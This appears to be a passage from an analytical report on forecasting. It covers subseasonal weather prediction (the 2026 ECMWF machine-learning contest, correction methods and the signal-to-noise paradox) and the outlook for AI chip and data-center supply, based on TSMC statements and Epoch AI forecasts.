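MicroDuet, built by MicroEnsemble, a team from Microsoft and several universities, won both of the first two seasons. It uses machine learning to correct forecasts from ECMWF's physical model. Talib and colleagues found that it beat the physical model significantly for every quantity and both windows, while the best system without a physical forecast did so only for rain. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the autumn the physical models of six national and international centers all did worse than climatology on rain. The average of their six forecasts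 did better than climatology, and MicroDuet scored 0.06 to 0.07, two to three times as high as that average.

FengshunHybrid, from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University, took the lead in spring and won the season. It combines three AI models with physical ones. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* does not list MicroEnsemble among that season's three top scorers. FengshunAdjust, which is related to FengshunHybrid, was leading the unfinished summer season, according to the program for the contest's closing webinar on 24 September (WMO, 2026). It averages three kinds of AI model and uses no physical forecast. Its lead suggests that purely data-driven systems are catching up, but a lead in one season is weaker evidence than the significance tests that MicroDuet passed across two seasons.

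More than 45 teams had taken part by the end of the first year. ECMWF (2026) concluded from their results mainly that correcting physical forecasts helps, and so does combining several models. The contest now continues with two more targets, the phase of the Madden–Julian oscillation and the number of days with tropical storms. Those forecasts should show whether teams that predict a slow influence well also predict the weather well.

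### Why simple corrections work

Guan and colleagues' method starts by turning the runs of a physical model into probabilities for the five categories. It then makes two separate corrections and averages them:

- One learns from past forecasts how much to raise or lower each category's probability at each place and time of year.
- The other blends the forecast with climatology and recently observed weather.

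The method retrains every day on the data a forecaster would have had by then. MicroDuet averages two versions of it, one of which starts from forecasts that a neural network has adjusted.

Forecasting centers already correct their models by comparing each forecast with the model's past forecasts. In tests on 2016–24, ECMWF's physical model with this standard correction scored 0.07–0.10 for temperature, 0.06–0.11 for pressure and close to zero for rain. Guan and colleagues' method raised the temperature scores by 26–37% and the pressure scores by 16–32%, and raised the rain score to about 0.07. On its own, the blend with recent weather beat the standard correction for everything except pressure in the later window. Recent weather can help this far ahead only if something about it persists, so the physical model probably doesn't fully use slow influences that are already visible when the forecast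 starts.

Much simpler corrections also did well. Lu Peng, of the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, came second for the earlier window and third for the later one in winter with a method that needs no training. It subtracts the physical model's average error over the past three or four weeks from its temperature and pressure forecasts, leaves its rain forecasts alone, and blends the result with the standard version. ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026) gives the winter scores:

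| | Physical model, days 19–25 | Lu Peng's entry, days 19–25 | Physical model, days 26–32 | Lu Peng's entry, days 26–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Pressure | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Rain | 0.013 | 0.065 | −0.005 | 0.046 |

The physical model's scores for days 19–25 average 0.044, about the same as the worked example above. Most of Lu Peng's gain came from rain, where the standard correction seems to discard useful information. In Guan and colleagues' tests, uncorrected rain forecasts scored 0.023, better than the corrected ones. But relative scores for rain can look too good in places where it hardly ever rains.

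Another team, CLINT, reached the top five mostly by adjusting ECMWF's runs for their average errors and combining forecasts with different starting dates. Its AI model was ready only for the last two weeks. Much of the contest's progress so far has therefore come from better use of existing forecasts rather than from new knowledge of the atmosphere.

### AIFS-SUBS

ECMWF's AIFS-SUBS model had skill for the storm component of the Madden–Julian oscillation out to 33 days and predicted the 2009 warming in half its runs. It takes the state of the atmosphere on two consecutive days and predicts the change over the next 24 hours, without any equations for air or water. It then starts again from its own prediction, reaching week six after about 40 steps. Its 24-hour steps give errors fewer chances to build up than the six-hour steps of ECMWF's medium-range AI model. Random noise inside the network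 makes each run different, and the training rewards ensembles whose spread matches their errors.

Schloer and colleagues entered a version of the model in the contest as AIFSgaia, with 200 runs per forecast. Over 29 weeks to mid-February 2026, its average score was slightly better than the physical model's at both ranges. The physical model did better on temperature, the two were level on pressure, and AIFSgaia was significantly better on rain in the earlier window. Schloer and colleagues rank it first among purely data-driven entries for that period, but Talib and colleagues chose AIFShera, another ECMWF entry, as the best of that kind. MicroDuet finished ahead of both entries.

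AIFS-SUBS models only the atmosphere, not the ocean or land. In the contest, it was significantly worse than the physical model at predicting temperature and pressure over the tropical Pacific, where the ocean has the most influence. Schloer and colleagues expect an ocean and land component to help. Guan and colleagues' correction method doubled AIFS-SUBS's average 2025 score from 0.03.

The model's main advantage is that it uses about 200 times less energy per run than the physical model, partly because it has a coarser grid and 18 levels instead of 137. On 4 December 2026 ECMWF announced that it had begun running the model experimentally in real time and had released its weights. The model's forecast from 29 November favors a mild Christmas week in most of Europe, about 1°C above normal. If weekly temperatures there have a standard deviation of 3°C, a 1°C shift raises the chance of a warmer-than-average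 week from 50% to about 63%.

### How skill fades with range

The contest covers a single year, but an international project on subseasonal prediction, which Vitart and colleagues reviewed, has a longer record. From 2018 to 2023, combined forecasts from several centers had skill over most land areas out to week four for temperature and week three for rain. This is compatible with the less impressive contest results, because a forecast has skill if it beats climatology by any margin. A correlation of 0.2 over most land would give an RPSS of only about 0.02. Between 2015 and 2023, the useful range of forecasts for the main circulation patterns of the Northern Hemisphere grew by only about one day.

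Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, measured how the correlation falls with range in ECMWF's physical model, using 102 forecasts from December 2023 to November 2025:

| | Days 15–21 | Days 22–28 | Days 29–35 | Days 36–42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Pressure | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Rain | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The temperature correlation drops by about 0.10 from the first of these weeks to the next, but by only 0.02 between the last two. Reichler and Roads's model runs suggest that this is because the starting state's influence runs out during the third and fourth weeks, while the ocean's remains. The correlation left by week six is presumably due mostly to slow variables.

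Dong and Mengaldo also trained an AI model to concentrate on that part. Most AI weather models learn to reproduce every detail of the map, including those nobody can predict weeks ahead. Theirs compresses each week's weather into a smaller set of numbers and learns to predict the next week's numbers. Because the compression is learned along with the prediction, it tends to keep what can be predicted and drop the rest. The model was clearly worse than ECMWF's in the third week, but significantly better on temperature in the fifth and sixth, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.23. This suggests that physical models leave some slow-changing signal unused at long range. These are forecasts of past dates, though, and the model's skill has yet to be shown in real time.

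### Windows of opportunity

An average over all weeks can hide large differences in skill. Suppose a slow variable is active on one date in five, and forecasts score 0.12 on those dates and 0.02 the rest of the time. The average is 0.04, but a user who acts only during the active periods gets forecasts with a correlation of about 0.45 instead of 0.19. An El Niño, a strong Madden–Julian oscillation over the Indian Ocean or a recent reversal of the polar vortex could each create one of these active periods, or windows of opportunity.

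Windows of higher skill are useful only if forecasters can recognize them in advance. Some weeks score well by luck, and a researcher who looks afterward for what the best weeks had in common will usually find something. If a researcher tries ten unrelated conditions, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. To test fairly, the researcher chooses a condition that forecasters can observe on the day they issue the forecast, fixes its threshold, and then scores every date that meets it, preferably in years that weren't used to make the choice.

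In its August analysis of the contest, ECMWF noted especially strong skill during the current El Niño and during recent heatwaves outside the tropics. The El Niño result could reflect a period of greater predictability, since the warm Pacific was visible beforehand, although a single event cannot establish this. A heatwave, however, is the outcome being forecast, so singling out heatwaves favors any forecast that leans toward heat, whether or not the forecaster had reason to expect it.

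The same applies to cold. A forecaster with no information could give the coldest category a 30% chance every week and the two warmest 15% each. This forecaster would score +0.29 in weeks when the coldest category occurs, but −0.04 over all weeks. When ECMWF compared models on three cold spells of January 2026, AIFShera scored relatively well in all three. Its good performance across the northern middle latitudes over the whole season is better evidence of skill.

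ECMWF reported in December that 45 AIFS-SUBS runs had predicted, 17 days ahead, the stratospheric warming of 10 November 2026. That would be unusually early notice, but how much this one success shows about the model's skill depends on the total number of runs and on how often similar numbers of runs predict warmings that never come.

### The signal-to-noise paradox

If a model is realistic, the real atmosphere should behave like another of its runs. The average of many runs should predict an extra run about as well as it predicts the real weather. In some forecasts, especially for the North Atlantic, the average predicts the real weather better than it predicts an extra run. Adam Scaife and Doug Smith of the Met Office described this paradox in their 2018 paper, *A signal-to-noise paradox in climate science*.

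The best-known case comes from a 2014 Met Office study led by Scaife, *Skillful long-range prediction of European and North American winters*. Over 20 past winters, the average of 24 model runs had a correlation of 0.62 with the observed North Atlantic Oscillation, although the individual runs differed much more than that correlation would suggest.

An example resolves the apparent contradiction. Suppose a slow variable accounts for 9% of the variance of a weekly average in the real atmosphere, but only 2.25% in the model, because the model responds half as strongly. The average of a very large ensemble contains almost no noise, so it follows the slow variable closely. Its correlation with the real weather is √0.09, or 0.30, but its correlation with another run of the same model is only √0.0225, or 0.15. The ratio that Domeisen and colleagues used for winter forecasts would be 2 here, within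 the range they found.

Researchers have proposed several causes, which may act together:

- Models may respond too weakly to the tropics, the ocean or the stratosphere. The weak teleconnections of the Madden–Julian oscillation fit this explanation.
- Storms help to keep a displaced jet stream in its new position, and Steven Hardiman and colleagues at the Met Office argued in 2022 that this feedback is too weak in models. A small push from a slow variable would then have too little effect.
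- The jet stream may have a few preferred positions that models leave too quickly. Kristian Strommen and Tim Palmer showed in 2019 that this could produce the paradox in a simple system.
- Part of it may be chance. With 20 winters, a measured correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.83. Antje Weisheimer and colleagues found in 2019 that estimates of the effect differ considerably between periods of the twentieth century.

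If the paradox is real, forecasters can recover some skill by rescaling the signal, without a better model. For weak signals and a large ensemble, a forecast whose signal is a fraction k of its proper size gets about k(2 − k) of the score that a correctly scaled forecast would get. Domeisen and colleagues' ratios correspond to values of k between one-third and two-thirds, or 56% to 89% of that score, so rescaling could raise scores by 12% to 80%. Guan and colleagues' gains for temperature, 26–37%, fall in this range, though their method also corrects other errors.

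Larger ensembles also help. In the example above, the correlation with the real weather is 0.13 with 10 runs, 0.22 with 50, 0.27 with 200 and 0.29 with 1,000. Schloer and colleagues suggest using their model, which takes little compute to run, for ensembles of about 1,000 runs. Most of the benefit would come with far fewer runs, and no number of runs could raise the correlation above 0.30. A higher correlation would require a model that captures more of the slow variables' real influence.

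The paradox also means that the limits researchers estimate by testing how well a model predicts its own runs could be too low. But Reichler and Roads's winter forecasts for the North Pacific and North America showed the reverse of the paradox, as the model predicted its own runs better than it predicted the real atmosphere. Untapped skill is therefore more plausible for Europe and the North Atlantic than for the world as a whole.

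## Chip factories: how far ahead chip supply is settled

The warm Pacific helped forecasters in 2026 because they could measure it in advance, it changed slowly, and it influenced the weather that followed. The closest equivalent in AI may be the capacity to make advanced chips. Factories take years to build, their owners usually announce them early, and the supply of chips limits how much computing is available to train and run models. Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that the compute available two years from now is "mostly determined today" because expansion takes so long. The comparison with El Niño is this report's own, as Leicht does not discuss the climate.

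The analogy with the Pacific is imperfect because forecasts do not affect the ocean, whereas chipmakers build faster when they expect demand to rise. Factories also limit how many chips can be made, while a warm ocean only makes some kinds of weather more likely. Most of the evidence below comes from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's leading AI processors.

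### From a decision to a finished chip

Chipmakers print circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. They name each generation of the process after a length in nanometers, and smaller numbers are newer. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI collected typical durations for each stage in 2025, and TSMC's executives have given others:

1. **Permits.** Federal environmental reviews in the United States took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Edelman and Ho expect them to cause less delay now.
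2. **Construction.** C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, put this at two to three years in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).
3. **Tools.** The machines that print the circuits come largely from the Dutch company ASML, which delivers them 12 to 18 months after an order. A chipmaker can order them while the building goes up.
4. **Installation.** According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the building for its second Arizona factory was complete by January 2026, but volume production would begin only in the second half of 2027.
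5. **Ramp-up.** Many early chips are faulty, and the yield, or the share that work, rises with experience. Wei allows one to two years for a factory to ramp up.
6. **Packaging.** TSMC joins the processor to stacks of memory, mostly with a method called CoWoS. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

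Wei's figures add up to three to five years for a new factory, not counting any wait for permits. A new process generation takes longer. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei put the time to develop the next one, A14, build the capacity and ramp it up at five to seven years.

TSMC has quicker ways to increase chip supply than building new factories. It is converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer production, moving work between older and newer lines, and getting more wafers out of its existing factories. Supply a year ahead is therefore less fixed than construction times suggest.

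### Will longer lead times slow the growth of compute?

Edelman and Ho estimated how the building lead time, the delay from a decision to a working project, grows with the amount an AI company invests in compute:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Building lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
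| Constructing a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Constructing a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From this, Edelman and Ho concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. They also argued that investors will not commit a trillion dollars at once but will pay for one expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next, so longer lead times delay every later decision. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expected it around 2035.

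Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold increases, so a single delay would move the date to about 2032. The later date depends on delays that accumulate. One way to reproduce it is to assume that each 2.2-fold increase takes a year plus the lead time added so far:

years needed = n + 0.17 × m × n²

Here n is the number of 2.2-fold increases needed, about 5.3, and m is the number of years that each tenfold increase adds. The result is sensitive to m:

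| Added by each tenfold increase | Years from 2025 | Trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.3 | 2030 |
| 4 months | 6.9 | 2032 |
| 8 months | 8.6 | 2034 |
| 12 months | 10.2 | 2035 |

Edelman and Ho considered 4 months plausible, but their main estimate was 8 months, and elsewhere they used about a year. They were also unsure because investors might find ways to judge returns without waiting for a product, and builders might work much faster. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Edelman and Ho were confident only that lead times would lengthen and slow the growth of compute. They applied the argument to a company's total compute, and thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of it.

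So far, chipmakers have started new expansions before earlier ones paid off. In October 2026 TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction, according to the Chinese transcript of its earnings call in Zhang Yaqi's *台积电法说会*. It had just decided to add another 3-nanometer factory in Taiwan, though none of the three it announced in April had begun production. If investors in AI companies behave the same way, the delays overlap and 2032 is a better guess than 2035. But a fall in AI revenue could make everyone more cautious, and 2035 would then look more reasonable.

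### TSMC's factories in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, with production to begin in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers. High-volume production in fact began in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. The second factory's date has moved more:

| Date of TSMC's statement | Start of production, first factory | Start of production, second factory |
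|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 2024 | — |
| December 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| July 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| April 2024 | First half of 2025 | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Began in late 2024 | Second half of 2027 |
| October 2026 | — | Third quarter of 2027 |

The original date for the first factory was right, though only just, and the revised date was too late. Forecasts for the second factory have ranged over two years. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC moved it forward from 2028 because American customers had asked for faster production. These cases suggest that a start date announced four or five years ahead is accurate to within about a year, but two factories at one site are a small sample.

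Total chip supply is easier to forecast than the output of a single factory, just as a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day's weather. Suppose that forecasts of the start dates of 20 equal-sized factories each have a standard error of one year. If the errors are unrelated, the standard error of the average start date is less than three months. But the errors are probably related, because a shortage of tools would delay many factories at once and strong demand would speed them all up. With a correlation of 0.5 between factories, the standard error of the average is almost nine months.

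Large investment pledges are less informative than dated construction plans. In July 2026 TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Analysts asked twice for a timetable, and Wei said it would depend on the market and customer demand.

### Shortages in late 2026

Advanced processors, packaging and memory were all scarce in 2026. In January Wei said that cloud companies had told TSMC that its chips, more than electricity, were the bottleneck. In July an analyst suggested that demand for the most advanced chips exceeded supply by 30% to 50%. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that packaging and chips from the 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer lines were still in short supply late in the third quarter.

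Wei said in July that the packaging shortage was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed a competing method from Intel because it would let TSMC sell more processors. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reports that less than 2% of output is faulty, so any large increase has to come from new equipment. Chen also reported market talk in July that TSMC would package at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, but TSMC had not yet decided which equipment makers would get the orders. Given the delivery times, tools ordered that month would have arrived in February 2027 at the earliest. Packaging supply for 2027 was therefore still partly undecided in mid-2026, when it was already too late to start building a processor factory to supply chips that year.

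AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. In December 2025 Micron said it had agreed on prices and volumes for its entire 2026 output of this memory. TSMC's calls since then give only indirect evidence of a memory shortage. In April 2026 TSMC reported that expensive memory was weakening demand for computers and phones, and in July Wei mentioned a memory company's gross margin of 86%. A margin that high suggests a severe shortage but doesn't show how long it will last.

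Cheaper components can hold up production too. In July Wei listed testing machines and power-management chips among the items in short supply. Since every AI chip needs all of these parts, the scarcest one sets the limit:

finished AI chips = the smallest of (processors made, packages available, memory sets available)

If there are enough processors for 10 million chips, memory for 9 million and packaging for 8 million, a new processor factory will not increase chip output until both memory and packaging catch up. A forecaster who tracks only processor factories could predict growth that does not happen.

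A forecaster also cannot measure future demand by adding up what customers say they want. Wei believes that each customer is honest, but says the total is too high because chief executives are paid to be aggressive. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate and sends teams to check the progress of American data centers.

### What this settles for 2027 and 2028

By October 2026 TSMC had given dates for most of the advanced capacity it plans to add in the next two years:

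| Addition | Planned volume production |
|---|---|
| New 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second Arizona factory, 3-nanometer | Third quarter of 2027 |
| 2-nanometer capacity across Taiwan | More than doubles during 2027 |
| Another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second factory in Japan, 3-nanometer | 2028 |
| A14, the generation after 2-nanometer | 2028 |

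A factory that starts in 2028 and takes one to two years to ramp up will not reach full output until 2029 or 2030. In January Wei said that TSMC's planned investment for 2026, then $52–56 billion, would contribute "almost none" to that year's supply and only a little in 2027, with most of the benefit in 2028 and 2029. TSMC has since raised the budget to $60–64 billion. The increase should also have little effect before 2028, and Wei attributed part of it to higher tool prices, which add no capacity.

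The maximum chip supply for 2027 is therefore mostly fixed, though packaging and gains from existing factories could still change it. For 2028, a forecaster can list most of the new factories but can't say exactly when each will reach full output. Supply in 2029 and 2030 depends on decisions companies have yet to make.

How precise can such a forecast be? TSMC's own forecasts for 2026 give some idea, because no factory it decided on that year could affect the result:

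| Forecast made in | Growth in 2026 revenue, in US dollars |
|---|---|
| January | Close to 30% |
| April | Above 30% |
| July | Slightly above 40% |
| October | About 44% |

*TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) also reports the 44% figure. If it holds, TSMC's January forecast was about 10% too low, whereas a forecast that 2025's growth of 35.9% would continue would have been only about 6% too low. TSMC's forecast would then have had no skill against the trend, even though the company knew far more about its factories than any outsider.

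This probably reflects how companies speak to investors more than how predictable factories are. TSMC's revenue reached or exceeded the top of its forecast range in each of the first three quarters of 2026, and Wei has described the company's projections as conservative. A forecaster could correct for that habit, much as weather forecasters subtract a model's average error. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of output, because it rises with prices and a shift toward more expensive chips. Any estimate of chip supply a year ahead that relies on company statements still seems likely to be off by 5% to 10%.

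Supply could also fall well short of the maximum. Most of TSMC's advanced capacity is in Taiwan, where an earthquake or a blockade could stop production without much warning. In April 2026, during a crisis in the Middle East, TSMC told investors that Taiwan's government had secured enough liquefied natural gas through at least May. The company expected no near-term disruption. But its factories, which last for decades, depend on fuel that Taiwan buys a few months ahead.

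### Who gets the chips

Companies can reallocate chips much faster than they can build factories. TSMC's category for high-performance computing, which includes AI processors, rose from 55% of revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026. Total revenue grew by 39% over that period, while revenue from this category grew by about 71%. Roughly two-fifths of the category's growth came from its larger share, though part of the shift may be seasonal, since phone chips sell well late in the year. Reallocation cannot drive growth for long, because even raising the share from 68% to 100% would increase supply for this category by less than half.

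The way supply is divided among chip companies also affects which AI companies can get compute, though it may hardly change the world's total. Chen reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced capacity, while Amazon's chip unit is getting more of the 3-nanometer supply. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that AMD's share of packaging will rise in 2027 and Nvidia's will fall. Each AI company must then divide its own supply between developing new models and running existing ones. Leicht expects rapid progress to shift compute toward running models, because customers will want to use them.

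Governments can redirect chips even more suddenly. In April 2025 the United States effectively halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in December President Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Someone who correctly predicted every factory's output two years ahead could still have badly misjudged China's supply of AI chips.

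### How much better each chip becomes

A count of factories or wafers also leaves out improvements in the chips. Wei said in January that performance had almost doubled or tripled with each of Nvidia's recent generations, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Suppose the supply of wafers for AI grows by 30% a year for two years, and one new generation of chips arrives in that time. Total compute output grows 3.4-fold if each wafer then provides twice as much compute, and 5.1-fold if it provides three times as much. The difference equals about a year and a half of growth in wafer supply.

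The manufacturing process accounts for only a small part of such gains. TSMC expects A14 chips to run 10–15% faster than 2-nanometer ones at the same power, or to use 25–30% less power at the same speed, and to fit almost 20% more circuitry into the same area. Most of the rest has to come from better designs and larger chips. According to Zhang Yaqi's transcript, TSMC already produces packages five times as large as the biggest area its machines can print at once, and is developing versions nine and 14 times as large. If a new chip is twice as fast only because it contains twice as much silicon, the same number of wafers provides no more compute than before.

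## AI data centers: dated forecasts against what was built

Finished chips can't be used until they are installed in a building with enough electricity and cooling. These buildings are large enough to see in satellite images, which Epoch AI uses to track their construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (4 November 2025) gave the months in which five American sites would probably pass one gigawatt (GW), enough electricity for about a million homes. Two have since passed one gigawatt, a third probably has, and two are still below it. Every forecast was too early, typically by about four months.

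### Measuring a data center from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the main evidence:

- **Satellite images** show when crews clear the land, finish the roofs and install cooling equipment.
- **Permits** give plans that are not yet visible. Backup diesel generators need an air-quality permit, for example, and their combined size is a rough guide to how much power the site will use.
- **Company statements** sometimes give the number of chips or the power supply.

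Cooling equipment is informative because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat each unit can remove, and calculates

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak overhead factor

IT power is what the computing equipment needs, and total power also includes cooling and other losses. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI uses a peak overhead factor of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

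At a Google building in Omaha, this method gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. Other checks were less precise. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 1.1 gigawatts (GW) could easily have 0.8 or 1.5 GW.

Opening dates are uncertain too, because a finished building looks much the same before and after its computers start running. By default, Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

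### How the five forecasts turned out

The forecasts were for total power, while Epoch AI's pages on each site give IT power, so the table converts between them using the factors above.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months late |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | February 2026 | By mid-June 2026 | 4 months late |
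| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026, "borderline" | 0.76–0.89 GW since June | No date in sight |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.81–0.95 GW at the end of November | 8 to 14 months late, if current estimates hold |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026, unconfirmed | 4 months late |

**New Carlisle.** Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the site at 626 MW of IT power in December 2025 and 910 MW from about 23 March 2026, when total power reaches 1.09 GW. Epoch estimated the March date from how long earlier buildings took, because the buildings have no external cooling equipment to count. Cleanview, which sells data on such projects, also gives March in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, based on its own satellite analysis.

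**Colossus 2.** According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had 490 MW of IT power in April, too little to reach the threshold with either factor. By 15 June it had 946 MW, enough with both. It may have reached the threshold in May. A stock-market filing by SpaceX supports these figures.

Each of the eight buildings at the Abilene site uses about 147 MW in total, so the site needs seven to pass a gigawatt. In April 2026 Oracle indicated that only two were running, and Epoch AI then moved its date for the last two from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists the other two as operating from 1 November, but that date is extrapolated from an earlier building, and Oracle gave no date.

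The Fayetteville forecast was wrong mainly about size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site has had 636 MW of IT power since June and projects no further growth. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will use them.

**Prometheus.** Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates 676 MW of IT power at the end of November. Buildings due later would take the site past a gigawatt in January 2027 with a factor of 1.4, or in July 2027 with 1.2, the usual factor for a company like Meta. Part of the error came from misidentified buildings. In April Epoch AI learned that five data centers and a tent in its count were not for AI, and removed them. Lack of power explains more of the error. By the end of August, 12 of the large tents that Meta uses as data centers looked finished but had no working power plant. Six of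 them may have to wait until mid-2028 for power.

The delays are large compared with how far ahead Epoch AI was forecasting. If each forecast is taken to mean the middle of its month, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach a gigawatt about two and a half months after 4 November 2025, but it took four and a half. Across the three sites that have passed a gigawatt or probably have, the wait from that date was 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as forecast.

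The default of five months from finished roof to operation may explain some of this. Epoch AI later estimated that two groups of buildings at New Carlisle took about six and seven and a half months, and one at Abilene took about eight. For the next two buildings at New Carlisle, it added four months to its usual allowance. Five sites are too few to measure this bias well.

Other forecasts in the same announcement were more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with computing capacity equal to 1.4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. On 30 November 2026, Epoch AI ranked it first, with capacity equal to 1.475 million. The first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin opened around April, a month later than forecast.

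### Did the forecasts beat a trend?

The total for the five sites came closer to the forecast than most of the individual dates did. If every date had been right, the sites would have had a combined 5 GW or more at the end of July 2026. Epoch AI's later estimates, converted with its default factors, add up to about 4.2 GW, up from 1.4 GW when it made the forecasts.

A simple baseline is to assume that the five sites grow as fast as the record for a single site, which has doubled about every ten months. That gives 2.7 GW for the end of July, which is 1.5 GW too low. The dated forecasts were at least 0.8 GW too high, since the forecasts had some sites passing one gigawatt by then. Watching the sites therefore probably gave more accurate forecasts than the trend would have. But the comparison is biased in Epoch AI's favor, because Epoch AI picked these five sites knowing that they were about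 to grow quickly.

The outcomes are also Epoch AI's own estimates, which can be far off even for the present. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had the computing capacity of 760,000 H100s as of late May, which would have made it the largest site in the world. Epoch AI now estimates 419,000 for that date. The database can also lag behind the news. Oracle reported its deliveries at Abilene on 10 September, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows the correction only on 28 October.

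### The dispute over delays in 2026

In February 2026 the energy research firm Sightline Climate published a much gloomier forecast for the whole industry. It counted 140 data centers due to open that year, with 16 GW of demand, and expected 30% to 50% of them to slip to 2027 or later (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). In 2025 developers failed to finish 26% of planned projects on time.

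Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the figures were worldwide and that up to 11 of the 16 GW showed no sign of construction. Since a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, most of that capacity could open in 2026 only if builders worked unusually fast. Sightline still expected 2026 to beat the record of nearly 6 GW set in 2025, and its database listed only nine canceled projects.

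On 1 April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data to report that builders had started on only about 5 of the 12 GW of data center capacity expected in the United States in 2026. Other outlets soon made the stronger claim that half of the year's US capacity faced delay or cancellation.

In June the research firm SemiAnalysis rejected this. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, wrote that the firm's forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had hardly moved in six months. It had changed by about 1% for data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other developers build and rent out. They made two objections to the figure of one half:

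- Sightline had missed much of the construction. The two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves.
- Most of the "delayed" capacity consisted of announcements without permits, power or equipment. SemiAnalysis had never expected it in 2026 and dated it to 2028 or later.

SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts to investors and technology companies, and the article promotes them throughout. Outsiders cannot check the full model. The 1% measures how much the firm revised its forecast, not how accurate the forecast was, and the forecast for the end of 2026 cannot yet be checked against the outcome. The total can also stay stable when some sites open late, if others open early.

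SemiAnalysis has also been too optimistic. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites the firm's view, from around September 2025, that Colossus 2 could have a gigawatt of power about three months after its first 200 MW. Reaching a gigawatt took closer to nine months.

Even so, the second objection is convincing, because announcing a data center costs very little. One developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 GW, mostly for data centers. The state's record demand is about 85 GW. Developers will not build most of these projects, so a forecaster who counts them as planned capacity will later mistake many of them for delayed projects.

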